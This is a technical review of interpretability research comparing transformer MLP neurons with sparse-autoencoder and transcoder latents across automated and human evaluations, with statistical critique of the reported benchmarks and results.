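SAEBench's automated interpretability score is a form of detection, with a language model as the judge. Karvonen and colleagues draw passages from 2 million tokens of the Pile, test 1,000 latents per dictionary, excluding dead ones, and use GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and judge.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the benchmark and gives the most exact account of the sampling. Each passage is a window of 21 tokens, and every unit gets the following mix.

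| Windows | For the description | For the test |
|---|---|---|
| around the unit's strongest activations | 10 | 2 |
| importance-weighted | 5 | 2 |
| random | 0 | 10 |
| total | 15 | 14 |

The benchmark first sets aside activations as strong as those in the top windows. It then uses importance weighting, which makes the chance of drawing a token proportional to the unit's activation on that token. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 on 100 tokens and 0.5 on another 1,000. The activations in each group add up to 500, so half the draws come from each. Weak activations therefore appear in the sample only if there are many of them.

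The explainer's prompt marks the active tokens. The judge receives the 14 test windows unmarked and in random order, and lists those where it predicts the unit is active, or answers "None". A window counts as active if the unit's activation on any of its tokens exceeds 1% of the highest value in the top windows. The score is the share of the 14 windows that the judge classifies correctly.

For a unit that is rarely active, the ten random windows will usually all be inactive. If the judge accepts a share $h$ of the four chosen windows and rejects a share $c$ of the random ones, the score is

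$$\text{score} = \frac{4h + 10c}{14}$$

A judge that ignored the description and always answered "None" would score 10/14, or 0.714. A judge that recognises three of the four active windows and wrongly accepts one random window scores 12/14, or 0.857. If a unit has $m$ equally common, unrelated meanings and the description covers one of them perfectly, the judge recognises $1/m$ of the active windows ($h = 1/m$) and rejects every random one ($c = 1$). The score is then 0.86 for two meanings, 0.79 for four and 0.74 for ten. The scoring therefore compresses differences between sparse units into the range from about 0.71 to 1.

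Ye and colleagues instead describe the test set as 14 texts, of which exactly two are active. They ran the neurons through SAEBench's own code, so the mix of two, two and ten is more likely to be right. If only two texts were active, always answering "None" would score 0.857, which is higher than any average they report.

The figure of 0.714 does not apply to a plain gated neuron, which has some activation on almost every token and may exceed the 1% threshold somewhere in most random windows. If it exceeds the threshold in all ten random windows, a judge that answers "None" scores 0 and a judge that accepts every window scores 1. A description as vague as "common words" could then score very well, like the "any token" patterns that fitted Gao and colleagues' densest dictionary. So the score a judge could get without a useful description depends on how dense the unit is.

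A high score is also weak evidence that a dictionary is useful. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked them both by this score and by how well their latents could steer the model's writing towards a chosen concept. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.30, meaning they agreed on the order of roughly 65% of pairs of SAEs.

### Running the neurons as a dictionary

An MLP block has the same parts as a dictionary, so Ye and colleagues could put it into SAEBench directly, treating the neurons' activations as latents and the block's input and output weights as the encoder and decoder. They tested all 118 layers across GPT-2, Pythia-70M, Llama 3.1 8B, and the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. For comparison, they used public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, with about 16,000 latents per layer for the Gemma models and 32,000 for Llama. Public transcoders were available only for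 Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2. GPT-4o, rather than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, wrote the descriptions and made the predictions.

They print the averages for one middle layer of two models.

| Units | Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| transcoder latents | 0.790 | – |
| SAE latents | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| top-10 neurons | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| plain neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| neurons with random weights | 0.679 | 0.656 |

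In both models, the SAE latents score 0.010 higher than the top-10 neurons, or one more correct answer for every seven units tested. They score higher than the plain neurons by 0.072 in one model and 0.066 in the other, or about one more correct answer per unit. Keeping only the ten strongest neurons therefore closes about 85% of the gap. Multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector changed the scores by no more than 0.004, presumably because those lengths vary little.

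Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs and transcoders offer an "observable but minimal" improvement over the model's own neurons, and that future work should use neurons as a standard baseline. They write that top-k selection generally had little effect. That may be true of the benchmark as a whole, but on the automated interpretability score its effect is about six times as large as the gap that remains.

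On the other layers, they describe the SAE's advantage on this score as slight but consistent. They show those results only in charts and do not count the layers in which the SAE was ahead. A count would help, because a lead of 0.01 could easily be chance in a single layer but not in nearly all of 118 layers.

Karvonen and colleagues had already used this score to compare the Gemma Scope SAEs with MLP neurons, PCA directions and residual-stream coordinates, and reported that the SAEs did consistently and significantly better than all three. They mention no top-k step, and plain neurons also score clearly lower than SAEs in the newer study. The main disagreement between the two papers is over which neurons make a fair baseline.

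The control with random weights is a fair control only for plain neurons, because it reproduces its block's output exactly and so must have kept all its neurons. Top-10 selection could raise the score of random neurons too, but Ye and colleagues do not report that case. The closest control for latents comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy with random weights. The SAEs from the real model scored only slightly higher, and both sets scored far above residual-stream coordinates. Much of the gap in scores between latents and random neurons may therefore come from the dictionary's sparsity and from patterns in the text.

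There is some evidence that sparsity alone does not raise neurons' scores. Ye and colleagues also scored plain and top-k neurons in seven Pythia models of increasing size.

| Model | Neurons per block | Plain | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2,048 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Pythia-160M | 3,072 | 0.734 | 0.731 |
| Pythia-410M | 4,096 | 0.708 | 0.716 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,192 | 0.714 | 0.712 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 10,240 | 0.707 | 0.704 |
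| Pythia-6.9B | 16,384 | 0.702 | 0.701 |
| Pythia-12B | 20,480 | 0.693 | 0.698 |

Top-k selection clearly helped only in the smallest Pythia model. It changed the average by less than 0.01 in the other six, so the strong results for sparsified neurons in Gemma and Llama don't come from a general property of transformers. The improvement of about 0.06 in those two models probably reflects something about their neurons as well as the benchmark's treatment of sparse units. However, the top-k scores of the six Pythia models are all close to 0.714, which a judge could get by always answering "None".

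### What the error figures allow

Every average in the main comparison has an error of roughly 0.25. For Gemma, the SAE latents scored 0.782 ± 0.274 and the top-10 neurons 0.772 ± 0.276. Ye and colleagues label the ± values as two standard errors of the mean.

If the label is right, the interval for the SAE's true average runs from 0.51 to 1.06, past the maximum possible accuracy of 1. The neurons of a random model scored only 0.103 lower than the SAE latents, a difference that would also be too small for the experiment to detect. The experiment would then provide no evidence for either a gap or a near match.

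The label is probably wrong. The formula in the paper's appendix calculates the standard error from runs on different datasets, but the interpretability score uses only one dataset. The figures look more like two standard deviations of the scores of individual units. The standard deviation would then be about 0.137, or two windows out of 14. Most of that could come from the small number of windows. If the judge had a 78% chance of being right on each window, independently, the standard deviation would be

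$$\sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{14}} \approx 0.11$$

even if all units were equally easy to describe.

On this reading, the averages are much more precise than the printed figures suggest. If Ye and colleagues kept SAEBench's default of 1,000 units, each average has a standard error of about $0.137/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.004$, and the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.006. The SAE's lead of 0.010 over the top-10 neurons is then about 1.6 standard errors in each model, so either result could be chance. Its lead over plain neurons is more than 11 standard errors in both models. The transcoder's lead of 0.018 over Gemma's top-10 neurons is about three standard errors, so it is the only small gap that is fairly reliable within a single layer.

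The same calculation limits how large the SAE's lead could be. Adding two standard errors to 0.010 gives about 0.022, so in these two layers the average SAE latent's score is unlikely to exceed the average top-10 neuron's by more than a third of a window. This supports the "nearly" in the paper's title, as far as this score can measure it.

Ye and colleagues instead argue that the differences between methods are much smaller than the variation across seeds and layers. This argument is weaker because a small difference can be real even when individual results vary a lot.

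### Ten neurons against a hundred latents

The top-10 neurons are much sparser than the latents they nearly match. The Gemma SAEs have close to 100 active latents per token, and the transcoder for layer 13 has 89. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparser dictionaries often do better on this score. On Gemma's layer 13, the neurons' score also fell when Ye and colleagues kept more of them. At equal sparsity, the neurons would probably trail the latents by more than 0.01.

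The random windows may add to this advantage. If activity were spread evenly over the units, an average SAE latent on Gemma would be active in about 12% of 21-token windows, and an average top-10 neuron in about 2%. Of the ten random windows, about one would be active for the latent and usually none for the neuron. Activity in a random window is often weak, and the explainer is given mostly strong examples, so the judge is likely to miss it. Real activity is far from even, and a few dense latents account for a large part of it, but the difference still puts the latents at a disadvantage.

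Keeping only the top 10 neurons loses most of the block's output. They explain 16% of its variance on Gemma and 24% on Llama, compared with 70% and 59% for the SAEs. Only the plain neurons, which score clearly lower on interpretability, reproduce the output exactly, so a researcher who wants descriptions of the whole computation cannot rely on the top-10 result.

Ye and colleagues choose the ten neurons with the largest absolute values, which keeps strongly negative activations. The benchmark, however, counts a window as active only if it contains a positive activation above the threshold, and the explainer's windows also come from positive activations. A neuron that responds to recipes with positive activations and to legal terms with negative ones can therefore get a perfect score for the description "recipes", with no penalty for omitting the legal terms.

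The latents might also score higher with a wider dictionary. Ye and colleagues tested one width per model and acknowledge this limitation, adding that few public dictionaries are available and that wider ones are not always better. However, this score generally does rise with width. Karvonen and colleagues found that it rose as they increased their own dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and that it also rose with width in Gemma Scope, whose largest dictionaries have a million. EleutherAI saw a similar but modest effect, with a gain of 0.03 or 0.04 from a dictionary eight times as large. Even that gain would be several times the SAE's current lead over the top-10 neurons.

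### A human check of 200 units

To test the result without a language model, Ye and colleagues drew 50 units of each of four kinds from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. One annotator, also an author of the paper, read the ten texts that activated each unit most strongly, from 200 million tokens of OpenWebText. The annotator saw the units unlabelled and in random order.

The annotator called a unit superficial if it responded to a surface pattern, such as a particular word, and conceptual if it responded to an idea that spans several tokens, such as a topic. Superficial units included a neuron for the word "now" and an SAE latent for "return" in code. Conceptual units included a neuron for the coast and a transcoder latent for college degrees.

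| Units | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| top-k neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE latents | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| transcoder latents | 16 | 11 | 23 |

The annotator could interpret 15 of the 50 SAE latents, 14 of the 50 plain neurons and 18 of the 50 top-k neurons. This agrees with the automated near match, but samples this small can reveal only a large difference. The true share of interpretable SAE latents could be from about 16 percentage points below that of plain neurons to 20 points above it.

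Transcoder latents did clearly better, with 27 interpretable units. A difference as large as that between 27 and 15 would arise by chance less than once in 50 such comparisons. Ye and colleagues give this little weight because most of the extra units are superficial, and the numbers of conceptual units are nearly the same for all four kinds. That is reasonable if the goal is to find abstract concepts, but a unit that responds to a single word is still easy to explain and receives full credit in the automated score. The human check therefore supports a near match in the number of units with a clear description between neurons and SAE latents, but not between neurons and transcoder latents.

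Overall interpretability was surprisingly low. The annotator found no clear pattern in 70% of the SAE latents, whereas the latents in Anthropic's one-layer model had a median rating of 12 out of 14. The annotator may have been stricter, ten texts may be too few, or the middle layers of a larger model may be harder to interpret. One annotator's judgments can't separate these explanations or show whether another person would have sorted the units the same way.

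After studying some labelled examples, the annotator also tried to guess which of the four methods each unit came from. The annotator was right for 86% of plain neurons, 28% of top-k neurons, 18% of transcoder latents and 13% of SAE latents, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. The annotator recognised plain neurons from their activation values, which tended to be small and highly variable, rather than from the texts. The check was therefore not really blind for plain neurons, and the annotator's expectations could have influenced their ratings.

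Ye and colleagues take the low accuracy on the other three kinds as evidence that the units of those kinds are similar. But the annotator also failed to recognise the transcoder latents, which were interpretable much more often than the SAE latents. So two kinds of unit can be hard to tell apart one at a time even when they differ considerably in how many are interpretable.

### Different units behind similar averages

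Individual units could also differ greatly even when the averages are similar. If one top-10 neuron in five had a perfect description, and the judge answered "None" for all the others, the average would be about 0.77, the same as Gemma's. Neurons that all have mediocre descriptions could produce the same average. The published averages are consistent with both cases, though a researcher looking for a few reliable units would much prefer the first.

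Overlap between the neurons and latents does not explain their similar scores either. Ye and colleagues compared the output vectors of the 9,216 neurons in Gemma's layer 13 with the decoder directions of the 16,384 transcoder latents. For each unit they found the closest counterpart by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. A second author inspected pairs at different levels of similarity. Pairs below 0.3 almost never responded to the same thing, while pairs above 0.9 did in over 60% of cases.

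Only 527 pairs had a similarity above 0.9, covering 5.7% of the neurons and 3.2% of the transcoder latents. 41% of neurons and 66% of latents had no counterpart above 0.3. Some of these may still be distantly related, since the best match among 16,384 random directions in a space of this size would have a similarity of only about 0.09.

Ye and colleagues then sorted samples of 50 units into the same three categories as before. Of the MLP neurons with a close counterpart in the transcoder, 23 were interpretable. Among units without a counterpart, transcoder latents were interpretable about twice as often as neurons (20 compared with 9).

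They offer two explanations for the unmatched latents. The transcoder may have separated polysemantic neurons into simpler parts, whose directions would differ from those of the original neurons. Or it may have invented features that the block does not use, which is a real possibility because SAEs trained on random transformers also produce latents with good descriptions. The transcoder's higher score would be an advantage under the first explanation but misleading under the second. Cosine similarities and lists of top texts are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because neither shows whether the model's behaviour depends on the feature.

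## Comparisons that need no written explanation

A score based on a written description depends on the explainer as well as the unit, so some researchers leave out the description and have the judge work directly from passages that activate the unit.

Paulo and Belrose also object that description-based scores assume any interpretable unit can be described in a few words. They would call a unit interpretable if people who have seen some passages that activate it can tell new passages that activate it from ones that don't, even if they can't name the pattern.

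Dropping the written explanation may raise neurons' scores more than latents' scores. If a neuron has two meanings, an explainer may mention only one, but a judge who sees ten passages that activate the neuron will almost certainly see both.

### Sort, contrastive and intruder tests

Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly introduced two tests of this kind in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), with a version of Claude as the judge. The sort test, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Circuit Tracing*, has four steps:

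1. The experimenter draws two units at random and collects the passages that activate each one most strongly.
2. The judge reads both sets of passages, along with the activations of individual tokens.
3. The experimenter adds a new passage that activates only one of the two units.
4. The judge decides which unit the new passage activates.

The score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 0.5. Dictionaries often contain clusters of closely related latents, and Anthropic designed the test partly to find out whether a judge can tell them apart. Random pairs are easier because two random units usually respond to different text. If one unit responds to legal writing and the other to Python code, a rough idea of either is enough to sort a new passage correctly. The judge also never sees a passage on which both units are inactive, so the test does not count false alarms.

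The sort test is surprisingly lenient towards polysemantic units. Suppose a unit has $m$ equally common, unrelated meanings and the judge sees ten of its passages. If at least one of them has the same meaning as the new passage, the judge answers correctly, and otherwise the judge guesses. The expected score is

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^{10}$$

which is 0.97 for a unit with four meanings, against about 0.63 in a detection or fuzzing test.

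The contrastive test measures a different problem. Anthropic's researchers often found latents that were active on one sentence but not on another that seemed to fit their meaning equally well. For example, a "flower" latent responded to a description of one kind of flower but not another. The researchers started from a list of about a hundred concepts, including the taste of coffee, the placebo effect and unbalanced parentheses in code. For each concept, Claude writes one sentence that involves it and another that doesn't but is otherwise as similar as possible. The experimenter runs both through the model and picks out the units that are active on only one. The judge then sees examples of a unit's activity and decides which of the two sentences activated it. Guessing is again right half the time. Gated neurons can be included only once a threshold is set for them.

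Anthropic chose which versions of these tests to keep by checking whether the scores improved as a dictionary's loss fell, assuming that a lower loss means better latents. This check is sensible for comparing dictionaries with each other, but it doesn't establish that the tests are equally fair to neurons, because the loss combines reconstruction error and sparsity, which dictionaries are trained to improve and neurons are not. Anthropic's trial compared six kinds of SAE and no neurons. The newer designs beat the standard one, but the tests were probably too coarse to rank the newer ones against each other.

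Paulo and Belrose's intruder test adapts an older method for evaluating topic models, in which people look for the word that doesn't belong in a list. The judge sees five passages of 32 tokens each. Four come from the same tenth of the unit's activation range, so they activate it to a similar degree. The judge has to find the fifth, which activates other units but not this one, and would be right 20% of the time by guessing.

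Having several meanings lowers the score much more here. With two meanings, three of the four active passages may share one meaning, so the fourth looks as much like an intruder as the real one does. The expected scores below assume that the judge can tell when any two passages share a meaning and guesses when that doesn't identify the intruder.

| Equally common meanings | Detection or fuzzing | Sort test | Intruder test |
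|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

A unit with a few clear meanings can score almost perfectly on the sort test. A low score suggests that the unit has many meanings, or that its passages have nothing recognisable in common.

The intruder test would be a good way to compare neurons with latents, but Paulo and Belrose applied it only to latents. These came from SAEs on the MLP outputs of four layers of SmolLM2 135M. On 56 latents, people found the intruder 65% of the time. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranked the latents much as people's did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.85, but tended to be lower.

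Accuracy also depended on how strongly the passages activated the latent. People averaged 78% on passages from the highest tenths of the activation range, and scores for the weakest activations could be up to 20 points lower than for the strongest. The most interpretable latents scored above 75% even on their weakest activations. Weak activity is harder to interpret in latents too, as it was in Anthropic's one-layer model, which matters when a study reports that neurons are less interpretable outside their strongest activations.

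### Thresholded neurons in an 18-layer model

Ameisen and colleagues used the sort and contrastive tests to compare neurons with ordinary transcoders and cross-layer transcoders. Ordinary transcoders are trained separately on each layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The comparison with neurons is on an 18-layer model, for which they trained both kinds of transcoder. They also trained cross-layer transcoders on the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku.

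The largest cross-layer transcoder for that model had 10 million latents and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. An average of 88 latents were active per token. For the neurons, Ameisen and colleagues tried a range of thresholds, each time setting activations below the threshold to zero and testing only the neurons that remained active.

Cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones on every measure, and both did substantially better than the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues plot the scores but don't give the numbers. Their charts show the trade-off between interpretability scores and reconstruction error, and separately between the number of active units and reconstruction error. Raising the activation threshold for neurons keeps only their strongest activations, which are easier to interpret, but removes more of the block's output. At the same reconstruction error, the transcoders'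 latents score higher than the neurons.

However, neurons can match the interpretability scores of a small dictionary if the researcher accepts a less complete account of the model. For a later experiment, Ameisen and colleagues set the threshold at roughly the point where neurons matched the scores of their smallest dictionaries. Ye and colleagues' top-10 neurons involved the same trade-off.

Two features of this baseline may have disadvantaged the neurons. First, the threshold removes all negative activations. ReLU neurons have none, but in a gated block about half of the strong activations are negative. Second, the threshold is the same for every layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in Qwen 3, the activation a neuron needs to be among the strongest in its layer rises about tenfold from early to late layers. In such a model, a single threshold keeps too few early neurons or too many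 late ones.

The neurons' poor reconstruction can also be partly fixed. On Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski first reproduced the result that sparsified neurons reconstruct the output less accurately than transcoders. The neurons' error was larger than the variance of the output, so a constant guess would have done better. They then trained one linear map to correct the sparsified output. With this correction, a model running on sparsified neurons matched the original model's next-token predictions more closely than one running on transcoders, although its reconstruction error was still much higher. Comparing the two at equal reconstruction error therefore favours transcoders more than comparing them at equal effect on the model's predictions would.

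### Strong and weak activations in Gemma 3 4B

Shabalin and Piotrowski also ran the sort test on neurons, with a more favourable baseline. They used layer 22 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B. That layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 after splitting by sign, and they kept only the strongest of these on each token. The latents came from a transcoder in Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's later collection of open dictionaries.

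In each trial, the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was given ten passages for each of two units, either two neurons or two latents, and then assigned a new passage to one of the units. Each passage was up to 40 tokens long and centred on the token with the highest activation. All the passages came from the same 10 million tokens of text. Each setting had 500 trials.

The experiment had two versions, one with top sampling and one with quantile sampling. For the quantile version, Shabalin and Piotrowski ranked each unit's active passages by their highest activation, divided them into ten equal groups, and drew one passage from each.

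With top sampling, the neurons scored about as well as the latents. With quantile sampling, they fell noticeably behind. The accuracies appear only in a chart, and 500 trials leave some room for chance. If both kinds of unit were right about 90% of the time, the difference between them would have a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{500}} \approx 0.019$$

so a real difference of up to 0.04 could pass for a tie.

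Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the top activations of neurons can be as monosemantic as those of latents. The sort test supports the slightly weaker claim that neurons' strong activations are recognisable, because a neuron whose ten strongest passages include two or three clear meanings would score almost as well as one with a single meaning. Since a few extra meanings would hardly lower the score, the drop under quantile sampling is more serious than it looks. Much of the weaker activity is probably spread over many kinds of text or has no pattern the judge can recognise.

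Quantile sampling also covers a wider range of activity for a neuron than for a latent. With 32 active units per token, the average signed neuron is active on one token in 640. In the sparser of the two Gemma Scope transcoders for this model, the average latent that is ever active is active on about one token in 3,700. The bottom tenth of a neuron's range therefore includes much weaker and more common activity than any part of a latent's range. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not repeat the test with thresholds that make neurons and latents active equally often, which would show how much of the drop comes from this difference.

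Neuron 5039 in the same layer illustrates what weaker activations can contain. It responds to "red", but also to words such as "transparent", "clarity", "display" and "visible". Two nearby neurons partly overlap with it. One responds to colour words in general, and the other to similar-sounding words, including "red", "ted" and "teddy". In a transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained themselves, two latents have only the word "red" among their strongest activations. A weighted sum of four neurons, including these three, approximates the output direction of one of the latents with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.58 for neuron 5039 alone. The latent seems to pick out what the neurons have in common, and no single neuron in the layer does this as cleanly.

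To see whether other neurons divide in the same way, Shabalin and Piotrowski took 50 random neurons from the layer and collected up to 4,096 of each neuron's strongest activations in a million tokens. They sorted the passages containing these activations into 16 groups according to which other neurons were active at the same time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared two groups from the same neuron and assigned a new passage to one of them. It chose correctly 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

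A neuron's activity falls into recognisably different groups, but the groups may still be related. The same procedure would also divide the passages that activate a unit responding only to the word "bank", for example into news about interest rates and descriptions of rivers, or even into two kinds of financial news. Applying it to latents too would have shown whether neurons divide more sharply than latents do.

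Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they ran no systematic human evaluation, so the near tie at the top of the range depends entirely on a language model's judgment. They studied only base models and mostly English text, and they report the sort test for just one layer, in the part of the model where they otherwise measured the most similarity between neurons and latents.

### Latents that copy single neurons

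Many transcoder latents are close copies of neurons, which Shabalin and Piotrowski call neuron features. A latent counts as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. For a gated neuron, they use the sum or difference of its two input vectors as the encoder, depending on the sign of the activation. In most transcoders, these latents form a distinct cluster on a plot of encoder similarity against decoder similarity, so the definition does not depend entirely on an arbitrary cutoff.

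The two sets of figures below differ in how strict they are. The first uses a cutoff of 0.6 in one layer, two thirds of the way through the model. The second uses a cutoff of 0.7 and averages over the second half of the layers.

| Model (size of dictionary) | Share of latents, one layer | Share of activations, one layer | Share of latents, later half | Share of activations, later half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
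| Gemma 3 1B (262,000) | 5.9% | 57.9% | 3.6% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B (262,000) | 8.9% | 63.8% | 7.2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B (262,000) | 15.6% | 73.7% | 10.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B (262,000) | 37.1% | 82.8% | 17.7% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32,000) | 39.4% | 64.9% | 31.1% | 34% |

Neuron features are a minority of every dictionary but account for a large part of its activity, because on average they are active more than ten times as often as other latents. Their share of the dictionary rises with model size in the Gemma family because larger models have more neurons to copy while the dictionary stays the same size. The 27B model has about 97,000 neuron features for 43,008 signed neurons, so many neurons must have several copies.

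The copies do not explain the near tie in the sort test, because the test draws latents at random, regardless of how often they are active. In Gemma 3 4B, only about one in eight of the latents that are ever active is a neuron feature. The other seven-eighths also contribute to the average, so they must be about as easy to recognise when most strongly active as the neurons are. But a researcher who looks at the latents active on a particular token in a late layer will mostly see copies of neurons.

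A neuron feature is also active on fewer tokens than its neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature is active about a third as often, even when the neuron counts as active only if it is among the strongest 32. The neuron's activation still predicts very well when the latent is active, with a median AUC of 0.977 in a sample of pairs from seven layers. (AUC is the probability that the neuron is more active on a random token where the latent is active than on one where it isn't, so 0.5 is chance.) The match was poor in 29% of the pairs, but the sample included, by design, latents whose encoders differ from the neuron's.

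A typical neuron feature thus behaves like its neuron with the weaker activations removed. This fits the sort test results. Where a latent copies a neuron, the two should be about equally recognisable from their strongest activations, and the latent should be more recognisable across the full range because it ignores most of the neuron's weak activity. Part of the transcoder's effect on such a neuron is to raise its activation threshold, which researchers could also do without training a dictionary.

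Shabalin and Piotrowski found far more overlap between neurons and latents in Gemma 3 4B than Ye and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B. In the transcoders they trained on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, 78% of neurons had a latent with a similar output direction when the dictionary had 32,000 latents, and 93% did when it had 256,000. In Gemma 2 2B, 41% of neurons had no latent with a similarity above even 0.3. Dictionary width and layer depth may both contribute to the difference. Ye and colleagues used a dictionary with only 16,384 latents, on a layer halfway through the model. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features are rare in early layers and make up more than half of the activity only from the middle onwards.

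SAEs on the MLP output also copy neurons, but less often. In one that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained for the same layer, 4.4% of latents matched a neuron at a looser cutoff of 0.5, and these latents accounted for 19% of the activity. Several of the studies with written descriptions used SAEs of this kind for comparison, so most of the latent activity in those studies probably did not come from copies of neurons.

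### Whether the other latents are real

Researchers may find the remaining latents easy to recognise but still learn little about the model from them. Shabalin and Piotrowski give three reasons to doubt these latents.

The first comparison is of how the block's output and the transcoder's output respond to small changes in the input. A matrix called the Jacobian records this response for each. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the two matrices had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The neuron features alone gave the same figure, while all the other latents together reached only about 0.05. By this measure, nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the block comes from its copies of neurons.

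Another comparison used pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. A latent that represents something in the model should appear in both. About 20,400 of the roughly 262,000 latents in each dictionary appeared in both, and 12,600 of those were neuron features. Increasing the dictionary size to a million latents raised the number shared to only 22,000.

Many of the other latents' encoders changed little during training. In dictionaries with TopK activation, the median cosine similarity between these latents' final encoders and their random starting points was 0.48, while for neuron features it was close to zero. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders at neuron directions instead, 92% ended close to a neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. The final dictionary therefore depends a good deal on the encoders' starting values.

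The evidence is weaker for JumpReLU transcoders, the type in Gemma Scope. Two of these transcoders, each with about 262,000 latents, shared 67,000 latents, but each had only about 13,000 neuron features. At least four fifths of the shared latents were therefore not copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these latents, which are the best candidates for patterns that transcoders learn reliably and single neurons do not represent. A sort test restricted to them would be more informative than one on random latents.

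There is also some evidence that neuron features affect what a model does. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in layer 18, although the model's neurons scored barely above random descriptions in EleutherAI's test. Switching off those 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition problems from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski later found 87 latents in a public transcoder that write to the same part of the output, most of them close copies of these neurons. Removing the contributions of all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6%.

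Removing only the 63 closest copies left accuracy at 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Removing both groups together lowered accuracy much more than these separate effects would suggest, so the copies are not the whole mechanism. Still, the low average score of Llama's neurons evidently doesn't rule out that some of them have a clear and important role.

### Concepts that single neurons miss

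The sort test draws units at random, but researchers often want a unit for a particular concept. To test which basis is better for this, Shabalin and Piotrowski used 113 classification tasks, such as recognising a text's sentiment or language. For each task and layer, they chose the single unit whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a simple classifier on it. They then kept the best layer for each task.

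Neurons split by sign did better on average than latents in all nine pairs of models and dictionaries. On Llama 3.1 8B, the mean AUC was 0.883 for neurons and 0.843 for latents of the smaller transcoder. Neurons were clearly better on 79 tasks and latents on 15. On Gemma 3 4B, the means were 0.877 for neurons and 0.849 for latents. These scores are for the best neuron on each task, so most neurons could still be hard to interpret.

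Transcoders were consistently better at recognising particular word pairs, so Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a larger test on 1,500 pairs such as "social security" and "public health". For each pair, half the examples contained both words together, and the other half contained only one of them in the relevant position. A neuron that responds to "security" in general would therefore fail on a quarter of the examples. They searched the first six layers for the best unit.

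On Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron in a layer had a mean AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for the best latent. The gap was much wider for top activations: the passage that most strongly activated the chosen unit contained the word pair for 75.6% of the latents and none of the neurons. A neuron can evidently help to recognise "social security" while responding most strongly to something else, so a good classification score does not establish that a unit represents the concept.

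In these tests, latents have their clearest advantage over neurons on word pairs. Word pairs also favour a large dictionary, which has room for many specific and rarely used units, and early layers contain few neuron features. The result is consistent with the near tie in layer 22 because it concerns a different part of the model and a more demanding standard.

The size of the advantage depends heavily on how the dictionary was trained. On Qwen 3 4B, the strongest passage contained the word pair for 21.7% of latents and 0.6% of neurons. Those latents came from a Matryoshka transcoder, whose training also requires smaller subsets of the dictionary to work on their own. With an ordinary TopK transcoder, the share of latents fell to 2.6%, although the classification scores were about the same.

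More neurons may also narrow the gap. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has many small MLP blocks and uses only a few of them on any token. It has about 92,000 neurons per layer, nine times as many as Gemma 3 4B. For neurons in the blocks used only on some tokens, the strongest passage contained the right word pair in 20.1% of cases, close to the Matryoshka transcoder's result on Qwen.

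## How the choice and description of neurons change their scores

Training a sparse dictionary fixes where each latent reads the model's activations and when it counts as active, and in the standard designs a latent is never negative. For neurons, the experimenter must choose where to read activations, how to handle negative ones and how many to keep on each token. The experimenter also chooses how much effort to put into describing each neuron. Some of these choices change scores by far more than the 0.01 gap between SAE latents and top-10 neurons in the SAEBench comparison.

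### Hidden activations and output coordinates

Arora and colleagues compared sites by measuring how few units Llama 3.1 8B needs for subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They estimated how much each unit contributed to the model's preference for the right verb, kept the units with the largest contributions as the circuit, and fixed all the others at their average activations. If the circuit is complete, the preference remains when the other units are fixed but disappears when the circuit is fixed instead.

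In this test, circuits built from hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs. With a more accurate way of estimating contributions, about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results. Circuits of SAE latents needed about the same number of latents. Gemma 2 2B and 9B showed a similar pattern.

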